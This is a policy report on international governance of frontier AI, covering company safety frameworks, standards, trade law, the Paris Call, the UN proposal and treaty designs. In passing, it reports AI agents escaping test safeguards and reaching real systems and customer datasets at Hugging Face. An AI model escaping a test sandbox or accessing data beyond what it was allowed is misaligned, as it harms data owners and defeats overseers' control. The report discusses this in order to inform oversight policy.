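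| Identification: which harms to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

A company could therefore nearly triple the median score by copying existing practices. Copying would help least with deciding how much risk to accept. No framework expresses that limit as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give a probability it would tolerate. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but apparently not OpenAI's.

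The frameworks are also very weak on unknown risks. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on having a process to discover new kinds of danger. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because most companies describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will use.

Some of the promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's policy, in the version the researchers scored, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI had a comparable clause. Such a clause is understandable for a single company, because its restraint might achieve little in that situation. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. A common minimum standard would remove much of the justification for these clauses.

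The scores call for some caution. They measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful company with a vague one. Stelling and colleagues chose their benchmark from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the assessment. The ranking is therefore less convincing than the gaps common to all twelve documents, which anybody can check by reading them.

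### What older standards can add

International standards are strongest in some of the areas where company frameworks are weak. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, compares five company frameworks with standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The main standards are ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI, and ISO 14971 on medical devices.

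ISO-type standards require an organisation to explain how it chose its limits, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how uncertain it is. AI companies rarely explain any of this for their capability thresholds. It is often unclear whether a "high" level for biological risk and a "high" level for hacking are equally dangerous. Companies also sometimes skip tests because a new model resembles an older one. Under the medical device standard, a manufacturer that relies on a similar product must first work out systematically how the differences could cause harm.

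The companies' frameworks are better suited to AI in other ways. They name specific dangers, set capability levels that trigger further tests, and sometimes bring in outsiders to attack the safeguards. Older standards rarely do any of this and are often abstract, and ISO reviews them only every five years.

The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes the possibility of missing a sales target. ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company could manage risk well under the first definition and still endanger the public, so a standard for frontier AI should use the second.

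Combining the two traditions won't close every gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) sorts the difficulties into three kinds: scientists may disagree about the answer, AI companies' practice may conflict with established risk management, or people may know what to do and fail to do it. A standards committee can help a lot when people fail to do what they know they should, and it can revise a standard that doesn't suit general-purpose models. For example, safety standards normally start from a product's intended use, but a frontier model has thousands of uses and its developer can't foresee them all. Where the science is unsettled, however, a committee that votes for one method may only be giving official approval to a guess.

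The Oxford paper covers planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and finds open problems at every stage. It warns that a short list of problems in one area doesn't mean the area is in good shape, because researchers may not have explored it enough to know what the problems are.

### How a standard becomes law

A legislature can give a standard legal force by naming it in a statute. In American federal regulations, such a reference covers only the edition that the agency approved, so a new edition has no legal effect until the agency acts again. A law that referred to the latest edition instead would stay up to date, but a private committee could then change people's legal duties without a parliamentary vote. For frontier AI, naming a dated edition and requiring the regulator to review it every year seems a reasonable compromise.

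In the European Union, developers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law unless the Commission shows otherwise, a rule known as the presumption of conformity. The standard is voluntary, but most companies will want to follow it because it makes compliance easier to show. European standards bodies can adopt ISO and IEC standards as their own, so an international standard could gain this legal effect in all 27 member states at once.

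World trade law adds weaker pressure to adopt shared standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, countries must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Peru won a case against the EU under this rule in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, but an international standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifying word, such as "Pacific sardines".

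Suppose ISO adopted a test for biological risk and Brazil then required a different one. A developer's home country could complain, but it would have to show that the ISO test was good enough for Brazil's purposes. If Brazil wanted more protection than the ISO test could provide, it could keep its own test. The rule therefore discourages needless differences without forcing a country to accept a weak standard.

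The rule covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services requires only that judges take international standards into account in some disputes. A country that loses a case can also often stall the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Trade law is more likely to influence officials while they draft a rule than to overturn it afterwards.

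### Who should write the standards

The main candidates for this work are like-minded states acting through the existing network, the same states joined by China, and all states acting through ISO or the United Nations. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for common testing.

| Who takes part | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | Fastest: the network published its first guidance 20 months after it began | Strong, but without China's testers | Weak outside the group |
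| Like-minded states and China | Slower, because a dispute over chips or spying could stop the work | Covers the countries where nearly all frontier developers are | Better, but most countries still have no say |
| All states | Slowest: an ISO standard often takes about three years | The widest knowledge of languages and local uses, but few countries can test frontier models | Strongest |

A standards body's legitimacy affects the legal status of its standards. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the body behind it only by invitation. A standard from a closed group of ten members would probably not qualify for the same reason, however good it was.

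Expertise matters more when drafting a protocol, and legitimacy matters more when other countries have to adopt it, so a small group could write and test one, then submit it to ISO. The Basel rules for bank capital spread in a similar way, with officials from a small group of rich countries agreeing on them in 1988 and more than a hundred countries eventually adopting them. China joined the Basel Committee in 2009. The disadvantage is that countries that join later have to follow rules they didn't write. China is less likely to accept that for AI than it was for banking, especially now that it has founded WAICO, which has its own standards to promote.

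It would be sensible to involve China early in the parts that contain no secrets. American and Chinese experts can discuss how to describe a test, count attempts and report uncertainty without helping anyone build a weapon. They already sit on the same ISO committee for AI. The actual test questions about viruses or software flaws could stay with national institutes, or with small groups that trust one another.

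### Too slow, or too close to industry?

Critics make a good argument that standards take too long to develop. The mathematics test in the network's first exercise was already so easy for leading models that it could not distinguish between them when the institutes used it. If a committee had spent three years turning that test into an international standard, the standard would have been useless by the time it was published.

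But some parts of a standard could last for years, such as the definition of risk, the duty to report how many tries a model had, and the rule that evaluators must not tune a model on the final questions. A standard could fix these parts and leave the list of tests to guidance that experts revise every few months. The EU's Code of Practice already does something like this by requiring "state of the art" methods. Legislators can also require developers to document their tests now, before a standard is finished, and prescribe a common protocol later.

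Industry's influence is the more serious objection. Companies employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and can afford to send them to years of meetings. A committee that only wrote down the best current practice would do fairly well on governance, where the twelve frameworks together reach 75%, but badly on acceptable risk, where they reach only 28%. The standard would then be vaguest on acceptable risk, where companies have the strongest interest in keeping their freedom.

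Excluding companies would make the tests worse, so it is better to limit what the committee decides. Engineers from Anthropic or Alibaba can help work out how to measure a model's success at breaking into a network, provided that independent experts check the method and governments pay some of those experts to attend. Each government should decide how many successful break-ins its country is prepared to risk, because that is a political question.

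## The Council of Europe convention, the Paris Call and the UN's proposed framework

Governments can agree on how to test a model and still disagree about what anyone should have to do in response to the results. In December 2026 they had three main international instruments for settling that, none yet legally in force.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What national law would need |
|---|---|---|
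| Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI | A binding treaty that awaits more ratifications | Assessment of AI's effects on human rights, and remedies for people it harms |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | A declaration by governments and companies | Safety standards, an authority to apply them, channels for whistleblowers, clearer liability |
| UN AI Risk Management Framework | A proposal to begin discussions | Common testing, transparency and independent oversight, if governments agree on them |

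### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024, after negotiations that also included the United States, Canada and Japan.

According to the Council of Europe's summary, each party to the convention must repeatedly assess the actual and potential impacts of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take sufficient measures to prevent or reduce harm. Its authorities must be able to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. People must get enough information to challenge decisions AI systems make about them, and have somewhere to complain.

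These duties suit a town that uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit, but they are much vaguer when applied to a model that could help somebody make a virus. A pandemic threatens the right to life, so one government could read the convention as requiring tests for biological risk. Another could concentrate on AI used in benefits and policing, and it would be hard to show that it had broken the treaty. The convention sets no compute threshold and no limit on acceptable risk, because its drafters wanted a text that would outlast particular technologies.

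Governments have even more freedom in how they apply the convention to private firms. A party can apply the convention's obligations to firms directly or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private firms, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will use its AI Act, so ratification required little new European law. If Britain ratified the convention, it could probably rely on existing regulators and some guidance, so a frontier developer in London would have few new duties.

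The convention doesn't apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention would therefore not cover a military laboratory's most dangerous model.

The convention also exempts research, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception looks wider than any in the AI Act's research exemption. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and got into customer datasets at Hugging Face, they plausibly interfered with somebody's privacy. If the convention were in force, a critic could argue that the EU had to cover such tests. However, the EU's declaration mentions firms that sell, supply or use AI systems in Europe, but not those that only develop them. It adds that other EU laws may help to fulfil the treaty, and European data protection law might be enough.

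A Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments' own representatives, would review how well each party implements the convention and make recommendations. Its reviews could embarrass a government that did nothing, but the conference couldn't fine it or order a company to withdraw a model.

### One ratification out of five

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not itself a member of the Council of Europe, although the ratification covers the territory of 27 countries that are.

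Fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed the convention. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring it into force by themselves, though none of them has a frontier developer. The convention would take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If those four countries ratified it just before Christmas 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

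The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. China has not signed. If the convention enters into force, it would therefore matter more for the rights of people in smaller countries than for control of the leading developers.

### Twenty countries and an American refusal

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway tried something faster. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried the names of leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and of the president of the European Commission. They wanted:

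- companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators;
- governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise;
- UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

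The leaders acted because AI systems had recently got around the safeguards on their tests and into real computer systems, and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace control. They also didn't want stricter oversight to widen the gap between countries in access to AI. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that 29 countries had joined by late October.

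President Trump took the opposite view in his speech to the UN General Assembly, saying the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The phrase suggests that he objects to who would be in control as well as to the burden of regulation. Vice President JD Vance had made the economic argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning against "excessive regulation" of a growing industry. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* reports that Britain also refused to sign that summit's declaration, citing its national interest.

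Trump's objection applies mainly to the proposed institution. The two sides agree more about what developers should do than about who should enforce it. A country could require independent tests under its own law without giving any foreign official power over its companies. A week after his speech, Trump signed the Joint Commitment, in which six American companies promised external checks on their monitoring.

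Governments now also disagree about what to call the technology. Bello describes American pressure on partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October, a statement from the International Monetary Fund's steering committee referred instead to "advanced intelligence technologies". Drafters may also need to avoid both terms in any text that the United States is to sign.

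### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. They produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which has three parts.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on dangerous misuse, such as hacking and weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This is close to the standard evaluation summary that Christoph wanted from the EU's AI Office.

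The second part concerns responsibility. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" matters for harmonisation because it would let a country without its own testers, such as Sierra Leone, adopt a standard from elsewhere. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a way to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use.

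The third part covers early warning. Governments and companies are to align how they classify incidents and promptly share information about serious ones, including signs that serious harm may be coming. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The other commitments are worded more weakly. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open models, but don't promise to withhold any weights. All signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

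The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need results. The Dutch version, dated the next day, adds verification, but neither version specifies who would verify what.

The Paris Call is also softer on testing than the September statement, which called for it to be mandatory before deployment. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing arrangements. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both documents, seven weeks apart. The most likely explanation for the softer wording is that the Paris Call also needed the companies' signatures.

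Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call at first, and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero, supported the text. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, bringing the Dutch list to nine governments. The companies on that list included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions but the United States didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks teeth.

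Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Most signatory countries will need a new law to do so. Canada, for example, has had no frontier AI bill since its proposed act died in January 2025. To keep its promises in full, it would have to name an authority, have it set or recognise safety standards, and open a protected channel for whistleblowers. It would probably also need new liability rules. France and the Netherlands need much less, since the EU's AI Act already gives the Commission most of these powers over developers.

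### Signing as a condition of sale

In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, Macron argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call.

Google could ignore a declaration more easily than the loss of its customers in 18 countries. France couldn't impose the condition alone because the AI Act sets the terms on which developers sell general-purpose models throughout the EU, but Canada or Japan could pass its own law.

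Each legislature would then have to decide whether "agreeing" means signing or complying. If a signature is enough, a company can sign and change nothing. Cohere signed, although its safety framework had the lowest score of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025. If companies must comply, legislators have to turn phrases such as "where appropriate" into definite duties, which amounts to writing a frontier AI law. The United States would probably also treat the exclusion of Google and Meta as a trade barrier.

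Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, supported a narrower condition at the same summit. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it has to be a condition of the sale. A government can put this in its own purchase contracts without a treaty, and a switch that works only for Barbados wouldn't disconnect a hospital in Norway. But a country with fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power with a company like OpenAI, so it would do better to negotiate the clause together with its neighbours.

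### What Guterres proposed in Bridgetown

The Barbados summit was also where UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". As he listed them, its elements are:

- safety measures that all countries share;
- similar methods of testing;
- clear standards and safeguards;
- a minimum of transparency;
- independent outsiders to evaluate and oversee the most advanced models;
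- help for every country in carrying all this out.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year and set up credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more transparency about near misses, which California's definition of an incident mostly excludes.

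Whether a year is realistic depends on the framework's legal form, which the list doesn't specify. Work on the Council of Europe's convention began in 2019, and more than seven years later the treaty still isn't in force, so a binding UN treaty by November 2027 is very unlikely. Voluntary guidelines that national legislators could copy are feasible, though Guterres won't be there to push for them because he leaves office at the end of December 2026.

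Two UN bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025 could help, though neither has the power to make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, assesses evidence and is not supposed to prescribe policy. It could tell negotiators which risks and tests have good evidence behind them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A framework that those countries helped write would have a legitimacy that the Paris Call lacks, but negotiating with all of them will take time.

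Many of these countries couldn't carry out a sophisticated test even if their law required one. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build their capacity, and participants in Bridgetown suggested regional pools of computer chips. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, calls for governments and investors to provide more money for this purpose.

Small countries can also contribute knowledge of their own languages, which large countries lack. On 22 November the scientific panel published a brief on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A Barbadian regulator, for example, can check whether a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Bajan, without needing a secret benchmark.

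### Canada's board and the models nobody outside can see

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed his proposed "technology stability board" with the other G7 countries in September and said the board would evaluate models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney thought a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense, as BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported.

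Carney's comparison and Solomon's description don't quite match. The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, without a treaty. It coordinates national regulators and reviews how well its members carry out agreed reforms, but it doesn't inspect banks, and its decisions aren't legally binding. A board that tested models itself would need staff, secure computers, the developers' cooperation, and a law it could use if a developer refused.

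The Financial Stability Board may be a useful model for AI. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital. An AI board could publish a similar list of frontier models. If national laws based their duties on this list, the EU and California would no longer need to agree on a compute threshold. The United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board, so the format is at least familiar to them. A legislature would have to let an outside body decide which companies its law covers, though it could keep the right to reject individual entries.

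Neither kind of board could assess a model it didn't know about. Two days before the Canada-EU summit on 30 October, Bello urged the two to jointly demand visibility of unreleased models. She cites a September paper by Bengio and others, who warn that companies with systems that automate AI research will first use them internally, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. A promise to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold would achieve little if the states haven't defined the threshold and can't see the model.

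Company thresholds are a poor substitute because companies can change them. Anthropic first set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at models able to "significantly help" some groups make and use them. According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met this wording on a very literal reading, although it didn't think the model posed the risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. The change may have been a sensible correction of bad wording, but a foreign government would have to rely on Anthropic's word for that.

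Bello's plan remains a proposal. At the summit, Canada and the European Union (2026) said they aim to bring their standards closer through CETA, their existing trade agreement, and to work together on AI infrastructure and models. They would need more than that to see inside an American laboratory. The Commission's powers over unreleased models are uncertain, and Canada has no frontier AI law to invoke. As a modest first step, the Commission could appoint Canadian testers as independent experts when it evaluates a model under the AI Act. Canada would gain experience and some knowledge of the model, within the limits of European confidentiality rules, and the Commission would get qualified evaluators, which it is short of.

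### From Seoul to Sacramento

The Paris Call names the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as part of its groundwork. These commitments are a good test of whether declarations turn into law. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

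Nineteen months after Seoul, California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. In the act's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The voluntary practice thus gave legislators both a model to copy and a reason to make it mandatory. Some of the promises survived the process better than others:

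| Promise in Seoul | California's SB 53 | The EU's Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must write one and give it to the AI Office |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | The framework must describe the company's thresholds | The company must set risk tiers and justify them |
| Stop if the risk can't be kept below the threshold | No general duty to stop, but the company must follow its own framework | The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |

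The Seoul commitments deserve only part of the credit. Anthropic had published its first framework in 2023, and the bill that became SB 1047, California's stricter predecessor to SB 53, was already in the legislature three months before the summit. The commitments probably helped most by spreading the practice to companies that had no framework, which made it harder for the industry to call the requirement unworkable.

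xAI shows what happened to the promise while it was still voluntary. In February 2025 the company published only a draft, which covered future models and not the ones it was already selling. It said it would finish within three months, missed that deadline as well, and published the final version in August. Nobody could penalise it. California could now seek a penalty against a large developer that failed to publish one.

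Governments broke a more important promise of their own. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on common thresholds for severe risk, and they aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. France then turned that summit into a meeting about innovation and investment. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participants had to hold their sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city. The summit produced no common thresholds, and the Paris Call contained none when Macron gathered leaders again in November 2026.

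Under the promise that became law, companies had to write down what the leading ones were already doing, and a court can check whether a document exists. The other promise failed, and it would have required governments to agree on how much danger is too much. This suggests that the parts of the Paris Call most likely to become law are whistleblower channels, incident reports and perhaps the shutdown mechanism, which an inspector could ask to see working. Liability for cross-border harm will be much harder to enact, because each government would have to let foreign victims make claims against its own companies.

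## Proposed treaties and how they would bind national law

The AI agreements governments have signed so far leave most details to national legislators, but several researchers have designed treaties that would settle far more in advance. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' own warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal article, addresses the more basic question of whether international law should govern AI at all.

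The proposed treaties would bind national law in quite different ways. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, which Bengio mentioned to the Senate in 2023. Belfield would combine an international AI agency with an agreement on chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would pause work on models that testers find too dangerous. The strictest design is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a halt led by the United States and China.

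| Design | Who sets the standard | Who enforces it | What happens to outsiders | What each member must enact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | An international AI organisation, with national regulators | National regulators, backed by other members' trade laws | They can't sell AI products to members and may lose access to chips | Licences for models, firms and data centres; import bans |
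| Agency and chip agreement | An international AI agency | National regulators, backed by chip exporters | They can't import the best chips | Checks on training, security and release; controls on chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes | The institutes judge the risk, and states enforce a pause | The treaty terms set no penalty | Three kinds of audit; a power to pause; customer checks by cloud companies |
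| MIRI's draft | A council led by the United States and China | Member states, with inspectors at data centres | Export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their AI projects | Bans on large training runs and some research; monitoring of chips |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would set up an International AI Organization to inspect countries' regulation. The scheme would work in four steps:

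1. Countries agree on minimum standards, and each creates a regulator to apply them to its own developers.
2. The organisation checks whether a country's law contains the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
3. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.
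4. The organisation can make these trade laws a condition of certification, so that a member that keeps trading with outsiders risks its own certificate.

Under the last step, a government would have to change the rules to avoid punishing a country that breaks the agreement. This is useful because punishment usually harms the punisher too, so every government would rather leave it to somebody else. But if a very large market left, the others might abandon the trade bans one after another.

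Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, requiring licences for training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. AI firms and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and data centres would have to turn away unlicensed firms. A country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, but would still impose any penalties itself.

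Under the certification scheme, national regulators would inspect frontier developers in their own countries, which would keep companies' secrets from foreign officials. The scheme also suits different legal systems, because two countries could earn the same certificate with quite different statutes. However, it covers only civilian AI, so a country's certificate would not be affected by the models its military laboratories trained, however dangerous.

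The United States is the bigger problem because Congress has passed no licensing law for frontier models, so under its current rules the country would fail to meet the scheme's requirements. Other members would then have to either stop importing American AI products, which few could do without, or make an exception that would ruin the scheme.

### The aviation, shipping and banking precedents

Trager and colleagues rely on three existing systems, the best of which is aviation. Individual countries enforce the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of them. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, which gave Mexico a strong reason to improve.

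Aviation also shows that a regulator can miss dangers when it certifies a product. The FAA, one of the most respected regulators in the world, approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. China grounded the model two days before the FAA did. Countries that rely on a foreign AI regulator would want the same freedom to act before that regulator does.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and navigation must account for much of that fall, so the figures are weak evidence of what certification achieved by itself.

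In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports can detain ships from countries that fall short. But a shipowner can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia without moving anything there, and many do. Ports therefore inspect ships themselves, and major maritime treaties require them to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably. Countries that import AI would probably also want to test foreign models, which would bring back some of the duplication that certification is meant to remove.

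The FATF, which works against money laundering, has the most impressive compliance figures. The share of countries that complied with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures mostly measure whether countries have the right laws, and the FATF itself found that many still struggled to use them effectively. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. The FATF has less power over large countries, as its treatment of Russia showed.

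In all three systems, officials can also stop somebody at a particular place, whether a runway, a port or a bank. But a model can reach its users over the internet, and anyone can copy published weights. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a closer precedent for the import ban. Its members banned imports of ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and later of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

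As with the circuit board, a customs officer would find no trace of an uncertified model in a car that engineers designed with its help. An import ban could cover paid access to foreign models reasonably well, but not everything that people make with them.

### Chips as the price of admission

Belfield proposes controlling advanced AI chips, which customs officers can count. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

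His plan starts with national law. A developer would first notify its government of a frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting. Auditors would compare data centres' reported use with what they found on site. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered late might be busy with a secret training run. They would learn only whether the chip was in use.

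An International AI Agency would align and monitor these national systems and spread access to AI's benefits. Belfield expects it to develop from the network of safety institutes, beginning with model tests and later trying out inspections. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, published a similar argument for a dedicated institution, which starts from China's July 2025 proposal and cites the IAEA as a precedent. The organisation China has since founded has no obvious role in inspecting laboratories.

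Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips, which would put pressure on countries to get certified. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would check at random that it was still where its owner said. Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies to carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase.

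This would work well on a country that needs foreign chips and has no dispute with the exporters. China, however, already faces American export controls and is building its own supply chain, so it would gain from certification only if certification lifted those controls. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, because exporters have other reasons to refuse. If they did refuse, China would be accepting inspections for very little in return. Belfield also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of computation, and he says his proposals would be much less compelling if it didn't.

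### A pause with conditions

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers could continue as long as they passed their audits. The safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and revise it. Above it, a developer would face three kinds of audit:

- **The model:** institutes or other public bodies would test it during development, with access to its inner workings.
- **Security:** accredited auditors, who could be private, would check whether thieves could take the weights.
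- **Governance:** accredited auditors would examine how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously, much as IAEA teams interview workers at nuclear plants.

If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make it pause. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply this requirement to military as well as civilian models, and they say the treaty needs both the United States and China.

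The proposed treaty doesn't specify how the institutes would decide. Suppose the American institute considered an OpenAI model acceptable and a Chinese institute did not. If either could order a pause, each country would have a veto over the other's industry. If only the home institute could, the treaty would add little to national law. A compromise might let a foreign institute demand another test but not a pause.

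The decision would also rest on weak evidence. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They add that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it doesn't show the dangerous ability being tested, but showing that ability doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. They would let institutes ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level, which puts more of the burden of proof on the developer.

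The compute threshold is equally unsettled. In the earlier proposals reviewed, it ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Countries could adopt some of the treaty's other provisions before agreeing on a threshold. For example, any country could already require its cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and to report how much computation those customers use.

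### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues think no regulator knows how to make superintelligence safe, so they want to stop developers from building it, possibly for decades. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models.

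Their most controversial proposal is a ban on research that advances general AI. They estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On that assumption, after *n* years a training run at the limit would achieve what had taken

10²⁴ × 3^*n* FLOP

when the treaty began. After five years that is 2.4 × 10²⁶, well above California's threshold. To hold ability constant instead, the council would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring at all. If the estimate is roughly right, a limit on computation without a limit on research would fail within a few years.

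A research ban would be very hard to write into American law. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. Even the government's restrictions on information about nuclear weapons have limits. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

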